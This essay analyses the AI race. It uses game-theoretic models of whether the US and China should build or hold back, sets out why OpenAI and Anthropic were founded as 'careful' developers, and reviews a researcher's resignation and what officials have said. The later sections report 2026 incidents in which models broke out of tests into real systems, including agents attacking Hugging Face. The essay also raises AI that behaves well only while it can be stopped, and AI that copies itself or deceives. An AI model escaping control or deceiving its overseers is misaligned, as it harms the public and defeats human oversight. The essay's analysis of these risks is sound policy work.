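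If the United States instead thinks China would lose control half the time, the 20 per cent divides into 10 points where China loses control and 10 where it keeps it. The expected harm is 10k from building and 10k + 10 from holding back, so building is better however large k is. Even someone with Compton's priorities would have no reason to hold back, because China's carelessness would make restraint just as dangerous to humanity as building.

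Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt, and print these payoffs:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 10, 10 | 2, 0 |
| Defect | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The paper's payoff table seems to list the numbers in each cell in the wrong order, but the argument still holds. By convention, the first number belongs to the row player. On that reading, a player facing a defector would get 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it would always cooperate and there would be no dilemma. If the first number belongs to the column player, cooperating with a defector brings 0 and defecting brings 1, and each player wants to match the other, as the text says.

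In the corrected table, a player should cooperate if it thinks the other has more than a one-in-nine chance of cooperating. In the small model, that threshold is 60 per cent when q is 30 per cent. Neither figure is a real-world estimate. But trust dilemmas can be mild or severe, so a government can't work out how much assurance to ask for just from knowing that it faces one.

### When each side thinks it is the careful one

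Models of this kind usually assume that both sides see the same risks. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, let each country develop AI at a baseline pace or an accelerated one. Coming first is worth A and coming second B. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost c. A country that sticks to the baseline against an accelerating rival has a chance x, below one half, of being first. The result is a prisoner's dilemma when

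(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and a coordination game, much like the stag hunt, when c is larger. The cost is the same whichever country accelerates, so neither can think of itself as the safer pair of hands. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that countries with different perceptions might choose differently.

In the small model, suppose each state puts its own q at 10 per cent and the other's at 50. If the rival holds back, building is worth +0.8, compared with 0 for holding back. If the rival builds, coming first is worth +0.8 and coming second −7.5. Building is better in both cases, so both states build. Since each is equally likely to finish first, each expects (0.8 − 7.5)/2, or −3.35, whereas both would get 0 if they held back.

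At least one of the two states is wrong. Suppose the true risk of loss of control is 30 per cent for each. The race is then worth −4.05 to both and has a 30 per cent chance of ending in loss of control. If both had believed the true figure, they would have been in a stag hunt and could have settled on restraint. Such a race can happen even if neither state wants one or thinks AI is safe in general, as long as each thinks the danger lies mostly with the other.

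A state's high opinion of itself makes restraint less likely than its low opinion of its rival does. When both states have a q of 30 per cent, each needs to be about 60 per cent confident that the other will hold back before it will do the same. If a state raises its estimate of the rival's q to 50 per cent, the confidence it needs rises only to 65 per cent. If it then lowers its own q from 30 per cent to 20, it needs 90 per cent. If its own q falls below 17 per cent, it builds even if it knows the rival won't.

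It is hard to tell from what people say about AI risk in general whether they would race. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* notes that Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of an AI takeover at 10 per cent or more, and argues that on such people's own views cooperation with China should be possible. But someone could give a 20 per cent chance that AI ends in takeover and only a 2 per cent chance that their own company's AI does, and it is the second figure that bears on whether they would build alone. The head of an AI company can therefore make an alarming forecast and still strongly want to go ahead.

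### How far to trust the model

The model assumes each state has a definite q, but nobody does. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that misaligned, power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. Roussel and colleagues base their figure of 15 per cent on surveys of AI researchers. In one, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome. Such answers make 15 per cent reasonable, but they fit 8 or 25 per cent about as well, and those two figures fall on opposite sides of the small model's threshold.

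A state that is unsure of q should use its expected value. Suppose it sees an 80 per cent chance that alignment is nearly solved and q is 5 per cent, and a 20 per cent chance that the problem is close to hopeless and q is 90 per cent. The expected value is 22 per cent, which is above the threshold. Its leaders could sincerely say that alignment is probably solvable and still have good reason to hold back if their rival also held back.

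Honest mistakes in estimating q make states more likely to build. If the true q is 30 per cent and three states estimate it at 15, 30 and 45 per cent, their average estimate is correct, but the state with the lowest estimate still builds, which gives the other two a reason to build as well.

People may not weigh expected payoffs like this. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a laboratory game in which participants chose between safe and unsafe development. In exploratory analyses, their unsafe choices depended on their position in the race and the players' earlier interactions. Participants' measured risk preferences did not significantly predict those choices after controlling for both. Unsafe development could persist even when participants faced a substantial risk themselves. Governments may behave differently from volunteers in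 a game, but the finding suggests that a state that has just fallen behind might build at a value of q at which it would have held back a year earlier.

Extinction, defeat and victory are also hard to put on one scale. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that extinction may be substantially worse than a rival's dominance. A reader of the August forum post argued in the other direction that, for an individual leader, building superintelligence quickly could make the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever. The post's author replied that government decision-makers mostly don't think about this, though heads of AI companies might. If that prospect raised G from 2 to 10, the threshold would rise from 17 to 50 per cent, so two people who agree on how hard alignment is could still disagree about whether to build.

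The most important assumption may be that there is a single winner. In the small model, whoever finishes first determines the outcome, so a state that joins a race replaces the risk from its rival's AI with the risk from its own. If the loser's AI can also escape control, joining adds a second risk. *Claim*, a short forum post whose author warns that the results were not carefully checked, compares these cases to flipping one coin and flipping two. It suggests that the two-coin case might be safer because it discourages racing.

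The small model supports this. Suppose both states build, each has an independent chance q of losing control, and either failure ruins both. When q is 30 per cent, the chance of at least one failure is 51 per cent. Racing against a determined rival is then worth about −5.8, only slightly better than the −6.5 from holding back. When q is above about 41 per cent, holding back is better even if the rival is certain to build. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* makes the same point in its author's reply to a reader, which says that if a loser's misaligned AI can also cause doom, restraint can be the only stable outcome across a range of high risks.

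The result that a state should race a determined rival at any q below 1 holds only if finishing first prevents the rival's failure. The two-coin version assumes that the two developers' failures are independent. If both used similar methods, they would tend to succeed or fail together, and a second attempt would add less danger.

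## AI companies founded to be the careful developer

The founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence all thought advanced AI could be very dangerous, and decided to build it rather than leave it to the people already trying. Since 2015, AI companies have been in something like the position of two states that can end up in a race neither wants because each trusts only itself to be careful.

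### OpenAI and the fear of Google

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". *OpenAI Email Archives*, a compilation of emails released through Musk's later lawsuit and on OpenAI's blog, reproduces the exchange. A month later Altman added that safety should be "a first-class requirement". He proposed that five people govern the project and decide what counted as using the technology for the good of the world whenever that wasn't obvious.

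Musk had two complaints about Google, one about power and one about carelessness. In February 2016 he wrote that it would be really bad news if DeepMind, Google's AI company, won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Even scrupulous care by DeepMind would not have eased that worry. He later told an interviewer that Larry Page, a Google co-founder, had not taken AI safety seriously enough.

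OpenAI's first answer to concentrated power was to spread AI widely. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, wrote in 2016 that if many agents had about the same capabilities, they could keep any one bad actor in check. An outside correspondent had already warned Musk that giving the research away might make the world less safe. Ilya Sutskever, who led the research, said that open-sourcing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI and the first to arrive improves very suddenly. Three weeks after OpenAI's public launch, he proposed sharing less as AGI came closer, and Musk agreed.

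By July 2017, OpenAI's founders were thinking about how to win the race to AGI. In an email that OpenAI (2024) published during its dispute with Musk, Sutskever listed what the organisation needed in order to build safe AGI: the best AI results every year, an increase from 600 to 5,000 graphics processors, nearly four times as many staff, and an overwhelming advantage in hardware. None of these was a safety measure, although he also reported some work on making image recognition harder to fool in the same email.

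### A promise to step aside

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of that project succeeding within two years.

A developer that only wanted somebody to build AI safely would promise to help an equally careful rival, as OpenAI's charter did, because it would gain nothing from beating one. But OpenAI would decide whether a rival deserved its help, and it left the details to case-by-case agreements. The charter also said that OpenAI had to be at the cutting edge, because arguing for good policy and safety would not be enough. OpenAI's later statement *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited the promise as a safeguard against racing.

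*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April, does not include the clause. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Such temporary cooperation is a much smaller concession than letting a rival win. Euronews (2026) reported the change as the end of the commitment to step aside. OpenAI still had the charter on its website in June, so it may have stopped mentioning the promise without formally withdrawing it.

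OpenAI also cut its mission statement in 2024 to a single sentence about benefiting all of humanity, with no mention of safety (Willison, 2026, *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*). The change is weak evidence about how carefully OpenAI trains its models, but it makes carefulness a less prominent part of the company's stated reason for existing.

### Anthropic's case for building

Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI after a dispute with its management and founded Anthropic in 2021. They said they wanted to put safety first.

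In its 2023 statement, Anthropic argued that powerful AI was probably coming whether or not the company took part, because more computing power predictably produced more capable systems. The company might have preferred a transition lasting centuries, but thought it had to prepare for the faster one it expected. It also admitted that nobody knew how to train very powerful systems to behave well.

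Anthropic argued that safety researchers need frontier models, the most capable ones in existence. It reasoned that some of the worst problems might appear only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety techniques work only on large models. It added that if large models are very dangerous, somebody will have to prove it, probably by studying them. This gives a careful company a reason to exist even if alignment proves impossible. Anthropic recognised that its research could speed up dangerous technology, but also that too much caution would leave the most safety-minded researchers working on obsolete systems.

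The evidence that safety research needs frontier models is mixed. In Anthropic's experiment with automated researchers, the models whose behaviour improved were tiny, while the agents that found the remedies ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Outsiders can rent such a model without building one, but they couldn't have run the follow-up experiment, which used a version that Anthropic had not released. So some safety research needs access to a frontier developer's unreleased models. This supports giving researchers that access, and it supports founding another frontier company only if the existing ones won't provide it.

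Sutskever co-founded a second company, Safe Superintelligence, in 2024 after leaving OpenAI. The company says its one goal and one product is a safe superintelligence. It plans to advance capabilities as fast as possible while making sure that safety "always remains ahead", and says its business model protects this work from short-term commercial pressure. This might well help, but it doesn't remove the pressure from rival developers, and the company doesn't explain in its founding statement how it would tell whether safety was still ahead.

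### What "race to the top" means

Anthropic also says it can make other companies more careful. Amodei calls this the "race to the top" and describes three ways it can work in the November essay. Other companies can adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes. Responsible practices attract the best recruits, so competitors have to match those practices. And when a company publishes detailed analyses of its risks, the public can better oversee the industry.

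He gives an example from hiring. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates do this, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this, but points out that people who want to work at Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever it is known for, so competitors may overestimate how much recruits care.

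A more recent example is the embedded evaluator, an outside inspector who works within an AI company with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to these evaluators in September, OpenAI followed its example, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence later called for similar steps. Mowshowitz welcomes the commitments but says the companies have so far not given evaluators all the access they promised, partly because they have intellectual property to protect.

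Amodei denies that the race to the top is a plan to finish a safe system before less careful developers finish a dangerous one. He acknowledges that a leading company can do more to improve other companies' practices, but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He adds in a footnote that a company can have some effect without leading. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is therefore running two races at once, one toward superintelligence and one toward better practice, and drawing others into both. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers even Anthropic's standard of safety badly inadequate.

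Whether the bargain is good depends on the size of each effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careless company with no competitor would have a 50 per cent risk of losing control of its AI. A new company has a risk 5 points lower and an even chance of finishing first, which brings the overall risk down to 47.5 per cent. If competition makes both companies hurry and adds 3 points to each one's risk, the overall risk rises to 50.5 per cent, slightly higher than it would have been without the newcomer. If the careless company also follows the newcomer's example and removes 4 points from its own risk, the overall risk falls to 48.5 per cent. Amodei believes that Anthropic's real effect has been favourable, but nobody has measured it.

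### Which premises Amodei accepts

The essay commits him to most of the build-first argument.

| Premise | Amodei's position in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Advanced AI could escape control | Accepts |
| Someone will build it anyway | Accepts, and calls a pause infeasible |
| A careful developer can align it | Accepts, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise |
| We are more careful than our rivals | Implies it about Anthropic |
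| Being first lets us protect everyone | Accepts in part, since good AI would help defend against bad AI and a leader has more influence |
| Racing does not cost more safety than it buys | Rejects at the present pace |

He rejects the last premise, so he can reject the conclusion for companies. But he also writes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, so who finishes first clearly matters to him in that case. His objection is that these states are authoritarian, which is part of the argument about power and would stand even if their engineers were as careful as Anthropic's.

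The two positions are consistent as long as democracies can stay ahead without rushing, and Amodei would protect their lead partly with export controls. If they lost that lead, he would have to decide whether staying ahead mattered more than not rushing.

He also calls a pause undesirable, citing AI's benefits and his belief that people can build it safely. Mowshowitz would like him to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. Someone who builds AI only because others will build it anyway should answer yes.

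### Neither too slow nor too fast

Holden Karnofsky, who has written extensively about AI risk, compares AI development to a race through a minefield where one mine endangers all the racers. He argues that a cautious developer has to move slowly enough to avoid causing a disaster itself, but fast enough that other people's AI systems can't overpower it.

Karnofsky hopes that at any given time the cautious developers will together be able to contain the incautious ones, either by stopping them from deploying misaligned AI or by stopping that AI from causing a catastrophe. Unlike the build-first argument, this doesn't require any single company to win. Three cautious companies near the front could contain a careless fourth, and would have no safety reason to race one another. Karnofsky suggests that cautious developers share safety research, make deals or even merge, as far as competition law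 allows. Once they were confident that a system was safe, they would urgently deploy it to fix security holes and watch for dangerous projects.

Karnofsky doesn't expect this to be easy. A company might make a system safe enough to sell with much less work than it would take to rule out a catastrophe, because training can produce a system that behaves well only while people are able to stop it. Even if safety needed only 10 per cent more effort, some of the many developers might not make that effort. He also thinks that much of what a cautious company should do goes beyond what the market would reward. Commercial pressure is growing. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was planning its own offering.

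Cautious companies would also have to recognise one another as cautious. Amodei and Sutskever had both worked at OpenAI and knew its people and its charter, but each preferred to start a new company.

### Everyone thinks they are the careful one

At most one of these companies can be the most careful. An outsider who knew only that three companies each claimed to be the most careful should give each claim, on average, at most a one-in-three chance of being true.

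A reader of *OpenAI Email Archives* suspects that other complaints would have served Musk as well as the one he made about Page. The reader argues that people like Musk and Altman want to do the most important thing and believe they can do it much better than anyone else, so we should expect them to spend surprisingly little time considering whether to join someone else's project and improve it. The reader adds that such people are sometimes right, which is the founders' best reply to the charge that their belief is self-serving.

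A sacrifice that one company made and its rivals refused to make would be better evidence. Anthropic can claim some sacrifices of this kind. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, and it has generally not published its work on making models more capable. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that the company sometimes does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice, but says that at other times it doesn't.

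New companies may also make every developer move faster. In her history of OpenAI, the journalist Karen Hao describes Amodei arguing, while he still worked there, that to gain a lead the company should scale up its language models as fast as possible but not release them immediately. The resulting model, GPT-3, prompted DeepMind to put more resources into large language models. ChatGPT later drew the managements of Google and Meta, as well as Chinese investors, into the race. Hao concludes that before ChatGPT, nobody else was putting unlimited sums into this approach, even in Silicon Valley. If she is right, the founders' belief that someone would build it anyway was partly false at first, and their own work helped make it true.

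It is hard to know how much this sped up AI development. Google had invented the transformer, the design these models use, and DeepMind was already a serious effort, so the same systems might have arrived a few years later anyway. In Amodei's view, those extra years would have been worth little, because models before 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. People who think governments and theorists also needed the time will consider the loss much greater.

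### Aligned to whom?

If a careful company succeeds in aligning its AI, someone still has to choose the AI's aims, and being good at preventing accidents doesn't qualify the company to choose them.

OpenAI's founders ran into this problem in 2017, while negotiating over a for-profit company. Musk wanted majority ownership and full control. Brockman and Sutskever reminded him that they all feared an AGI dictatorship under Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's head, and wrote that it would therefore be a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. Altman now compares AGI to Tolkien's ring of power, and according to Euronews he thinks the only solution is to share the technology broadly so that no one has the ring.

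That would ease the fear of dictatorship, but it makes it harder to protect anyone from careless developers. Any company or coalition strong enough to stop them already has something like the power a dictator would want. If everyone has powerful AI instead, so does the unscrupulous person in Sutskever's 2016 email. Brockman hoped that many equal systems would keep one another in check. This might work against a would-be dictator, but it is less reassuring as protection against an accident that only has to happen once.

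Yudkowsky and Soares think it is too early to argue about whose goals an AI should pursue. On the *If Anyone Builds It* website, they recommend that people who must discuss the question favour proposals that give nobody a reason to race. They propose "coherent extrapolated volition". Roughly, the AI would look for what all living people would agree on if they knew more and were more the people they wished to be. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to have worked out the details. If rivals trusted such a plan, each would lose less by coming second, but they would first have to trust whoever was building the system to carry it out.

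### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic partly because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. He resigned in September 2026, two months before his shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In his statement, quoted in Calcalist's *Gambling with our lives*, he wrote that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed how much was at stake. He said that people at Anthropic had, but that they were "locked in a race to get there first". He said they believed no one else would act responsibly, so they had to do it themselves.

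This account presents premise 4 as a motive, and it comes from someone who had just worked there. Amodei denies in his November essay that it is Anthropic's strategy. But Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, had largely supported Coxon's description. Nolan quotes Marks, speaking for himself, as saying companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. The reasons employees give themselves for staying may differ from their company's official strategy.

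Coxon left Anthropic even though he found its safety efforts genuine, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek account of his interview with the Wall Street Journal. He had concluded that no company could build AGI responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. He could therefore accept that Anthropic is the most careful company and still reject its strategy, because even the most careful company may not be careful enough. Marks said that researchers have no reliable way to align these systems, only methods that "nudge" them toward better behaviour.

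Anthropic's defenders can reply that even a slightly safer builder is worth having if someone will build AI regardless. Coxon answers that hurrying through alignment should require "extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available." He compares a careful company in a race with both a careless one and a coordinated slowdown. Comparing it only with the careless company assumes that a slowdown won't happen.

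Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complains that the researcher offered no documents, no examples of leaders ignoring warnings and no legislation. She quotes the journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused him of "fomenting fear" that would lead to terrible policy, and Ian Krietzberg of Puck News, who said he had revealed no specific wrongdoing. Forlini still credits him with giving up his shares and making it easier for other researchers to speak.

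These criticisms are fair to make of his claim that neither company is acting responsibly, because outsiders can't check that claim without evidence. They matter less to his argument about racing, because the companies have published most of the reasoning he attacks. He also did suggest a drastic remedy, writing that preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on improving what models can do.

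City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that Anthropic answered that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. It pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and its policy on when to slow down. Its claim about safeguards may be true and still not address Coxon's complaint that even the industry's best are not good enough for superintelligence. Hubinger had also just said publicly that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. He later clarified that he considered today's models low risk and worried about future systems that could repeatedly improve themselves, according to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*.

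### Greater care and the incidents of 2026

If Anthropic is more careful than OpenAI, the difference should show when something goes wrong. In the summer of 2026, the two companies announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of tests and into real computer systems. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* reports that both paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and other safeguards.

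OpenAI's incident was more serious because hundreds of its agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. That counts slightly in Anthropic's favour, but the companies ran different tests on different models, and an unlucky test setup could explain much of the gap. The similarity between the incidents seems more informative to me than the difference. Two companies with different reputations for safety had the same kind of failure in the same year, as one would expect if both rely on similar, unreliable training methods.

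The companies' next actions don't clearly distinguish them either. OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August, after pausing some of its training, it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra. Nolan reports that Anthropic was also said to be working on more powerful models. In November Anthropic delayed training its latest model, which is better evidence of care than a statement about safeguards because delaying costs money.

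Openness is another possible test, and Anthropic has not clearly passed it. Congressman Greg Casar wrote to Amodei in August with questions about the incidents. In a second letter, Casar (2026) called Anthropic's response insufficient, saying the company had not released the logs he asked for or fully answered most of his questions. He had asked, among other things, how many times in the past year a model in use inside Anthropic had acted outside the limits set for it. If every company had to answer that question in the same way, outsiders could begin to compare them.

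## What American and Chinese officials say about danger and winning

Anthropic and OpenAI have explained at length why they build technology they consider dangerous. Officials mostly give their reasons in interviews, social media posts and short recommendations, so it is easy to mistake a different argument for the build-first one.

An official makes the build-first argument only if they acknowledge a danger from AI itself, say that a careful builder can manage it, and conclude that their own side must therefore win. Danger from AI itself means a system acting against its makers' intentions, so fear of Chinese hackers using AI doesn't count. Worrying about both AI and China isn't enough either, unless the official gives the danger of AI as a reason to beat China.

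None of these speakers clearly does all three:

| Speaker | Danger from AI itself? | Can a careful builder manage it? | Must our side win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-China Commission, 2024 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Yes |
| JD Vance, 2025 | Doesn't dispute it | Doesn't say | Doubts America could pause alone |
| Scott Bessent, 2026 | Ranks it below China | Doesn't say | Yes |
| Donald Trump, 2026 | Mostly denies it | Says little | Yes |
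| Kevin Hassett, 2026 | Yes | Implies it | Yes, because of malevolent rivals |
| Mike Johnson, 2026 | Yes | Implies it | Yes, for national security |
| Xi Jinping, 2026 | Implies it | Implies it | Wants China to compete, for other reasons |
| China's cyberspace regulator, 2025 and 2026 | Yes | Implies it | No |
| Chen Yixin, 2026 | Stresses misuse by foreigners | Doesn't say | Treats AI as a contest with America |

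### The call for a new Manhattan Project

Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to report on how trade with China affects national security. All 12 members approved its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), whose first recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commissioners wanted multiyear government contracts for AI, cloud and data centre companies, and a top defence-priority rating for the supplies they would need.

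The commission defined AGI as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. Such an AI would presumably also surpass the people responsible for controlling it, but the recommendation mentions no danger from AI itself and includes no plan for managing one. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, argued that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power, as Tong reported in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*.

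The recommendation may not reflect much thought about AGI. The Hyperdimensional newsletter post *questions unasked and unanswered* says that the recommendation reads like an insertion, and that "AGI" and "Manhattan Project" seem to appear nowhere else in the 800-page report. The journalist Garrison Lovely wrote in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* that the commission had only "threadbare evidence" for its call. At the least, 12 commissioners from both parties were willing to endorse a race to AGI without discussing whether anyone could control the result.

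### Vance on whether America could pause

In May 2025 the columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Vice President JD Vance for The New York Times' *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (2025). Vance said he had read the paper by Douthat's previous guest, who had predicted imminent doom from AI. Vance's own worries were mostly about how people would use AI. He feared that teenagers would prefer chatbots to each other, and that the world might soon have no cybersecurity.

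Douthat then asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know. If America paused and China did not, he said, Americans might find themselves "enslaved to PRC-mediated AI".

Vance's answer is more candid than most, but it doesn't address Douthat's question, which was about AI that nobody could control. Vance said instead that he feared AI controlled by China. In Douthat's scenario, that fear makes sense only if Chinese engineers could control AI after American engineers had failed to, or if only American systems were flawed. Vance didn't say which he had in mind.

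Vance has since sounded both more enthusiastic about AI and more uneasy. He told the radio host Glenn Beck that dominance in AI is critical to military defence, according to Blaze Media's *'Full pedal to the metal'*. By September 2026 he saw "some really, really weird spiritual dark energy" around some uses of AI, according to Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026). His unease was partly about people treating AI as a person, which is a different problem from losing control of it.

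### Bessent and Trump on winning

In June 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the Economic Club of New York that the "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). An openly hostile Chinese account, 观察者网's *美财长大放厥词：AI的最大风险是中国超越美国* (2026), adds that he ranked this above worries about safety and jobs. He also claimed that China was willing to discuss AI only because America was ahead.

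On 8 September Bessent went further, saying "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," according to Bloomberg's *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. He was describing the loss of a competition in the way that people who fear extinction from AI describe losing control of it. NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* also quotes him saying "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause." So he believes that someone will build advanced AI whatever America does, but he gives no view on whether anyone can align it. His audience may partly explain this. Bloomberg thought he was addressing Americans who object to data centres near their homes, and he had little reason to mention extinction while defending data centres.

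Trump comes closest to denying the danger. On 13 September, the day after Amodei called for slower development, reporters in Ireland asked the president about it. He said that "negative forces" were bringing up "things that won't happen", and that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). Later that day he insisted that he wasn't downplaying the risks, and said AI would do far more good than harm. On another occasion, a reporter asked whether he was concerned about human extinction. He replied, "No, I don't have any," as quoted in an investment newsletter, Banyan Hill's *The Big Problem With Slowing Down AI*. He was concerned that America might not win.

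The Associated Press also summarised Trump as saying that winning would help address the risks of AI. That would put him close to the argument for building safe AI first, but the agency doesn't quote him making that connection. If he thinks the worst outcomes won't happen, he has little need to win in order to prevent them.

In June Trump did respond to one risk by signing an order under which companies can volunteer to have the government test the hacking abilities of their most powerful models for up to 30 days before a wider release. But in September he told the United Nations that he rejected "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI, as The Conversation's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026) reports.

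### The officials who come closest

Kevin Hassett, who directs the White House National Economic Council, nearly makes the whole argument. In Anews' *White House economic adviser downplays market risks from AI safety warnings* (2026), he acknowledges the risk that autonomous agents will compromise cybersecurity. He supports placing independent inspectors inside AI companies and compares them to bank supervisors, so he seems to think careful oversight can manage the risk. He wants America to have the best AI because he sees a "far bigger risk" in a "malevolent actor" having a better AI than the one protecting Americans.

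But Hassett's reason for winning is the threat from a malicious rival that has good control of its AI and uses it to make biological weapons. His case for staying ahead would be just as strong if alignment turned out to be easy.

US House Speaker Mike Johnson also comes close to this argument. He told the Associated Press that Congress needed "some guardrails, some safety measures" so that AI "doesn't run away". He also said America must not lose its edge over China, because that would threaten national security, but he did not present either view as a reason for the other.

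Other politicians who take loss of control seriously want to slow down or regulate. Hakeem Jeffries, who leads the Democrats in the House, called for action to slow development. Susan Rice, a former national security adviser, named loss of human control as one of her two greatest worries in The Contrarian's *What Do Dictators and Rogue AI Have in Common?*, and objected to letting the companies regulate themselves. David Sacks, who co-chairs a White House council on science and technology, told company leaders that if they didn't want superintelligence, they could simply agree not to build it. He was needling them, but his remark is a fair objection to the argument that somebody will build it anyway.

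Officials may say more in private. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Axios reporters who had spoken to senior Biden officials off the record. These officials worried about ethics, misinformation and lost jobs, but told the reporters that they calculated every move to stop China from winning. Loss of control isn't among the worries listed. Some people who worked on Biden's chip export limits did know the subject well, and one had researched existential risk at Oxford. They may be the people in government most likely to have accepted the full build-first argument, though their careers don't prove that they did.

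### Xi, the regulator and the security minister

China's government has described loss of control more plainly than any serving American official above. The country's top cyberspace regulator updates its AI Safety Governance Framework every year. In the 2025 edition, quoted in a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint (2026), the regulator warned that AI might make sudden leaps in intelligence, acquire resources, copy itself and become self-aware, and that it might then seek power and "pose risks of competing with humanity for control". In the 2026 edition, the regulator added that AI was becoming more capable of acting on people's behalf, affecting the physical world and deceiving.

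A regulator that publishes a framework for governing a danger presumably thinks rules can help control it. Mint quotes nothing from either edition about needing to beat America.

Xi Jinping told a national AI conference in July 2026, "We should ensure that AI is always under human control." That implies both that people could lose control and that they can keep it. He also opposed overextending the idea of national security and putting one country's security above that of others, which Mint read as criticism of American limits on chip exports. Xi has also said that AI will determine whether China can compete globally, but he did not present China's success as the way to keep AI under control.

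Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an article in state media the day after Amodei's call to slow down. He listed threats from AI to Communist Party rule, critical infrastructure, data security and the military, and said they would be especially serious if foreign adversaries exploited AI. Mint also quotes a top official, apparently Chen, calling AI the "core engine of a new round of technological revolution" and the main battleground of China's rivalry with the United States. Chen's position is roughly the same as Hassett's, except that it doesn't include inspectors.

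On the day the regulator published its warning about deceptive AI, a foreign ministry spokesman dismissed American calls to slow down as "fearmongering". Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, argues that Americans have tied safety to export controls so closely that China is reluctant to discuss either, according to The News International's *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?* (2026). So a Chinese official can believe that AI might escape human control and still distrust an American who raises that risk while asking for tighter chip controls.

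### What Chinese developers think

Some engineers at China's leading AI companies told the Journal that existential danger seemed remote, because the technology was still immature and their own models were months or more behind America's. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, said that people at American companies may see more dangerous things. She added that Chinese researchers don't have the same culture of assessing AI's effects on society.

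This evidence comes from only a few conversations, and at least one Chinese company has plans that sound much like those of its American competitors. Tang Jie, who co-founded Z.AI, told employees in July that the company would spend two years working toward AI that can improve itself. He also promised "extreme safety governance", including billions of dollars for understanding how AI makes decisions. Tang treats safety as a problem that money and effort can reduce while the company pushes ahead. The complete build-first argument would also claim that Z.AI has to succeed because others would be less careful.

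### How companies promoted the race

Officials may get some of their case for winning from AI companies rather than from a belief that alignment is solvable. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* previews research by four writers, including Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, on how the industry has used the idea of a race with China. They trace the idea through advertisements, white papers and congressional testimony, starting in 2017, and compare what companies said with what they stood to gain.

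Samm Sacks of the think tank New America said that you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave America behind its Chinese competitors. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as America. His company won a $249 million Defense Department contract in 2022, and the department's request for AI money rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. In January 2025, Wang bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win "the AI War".

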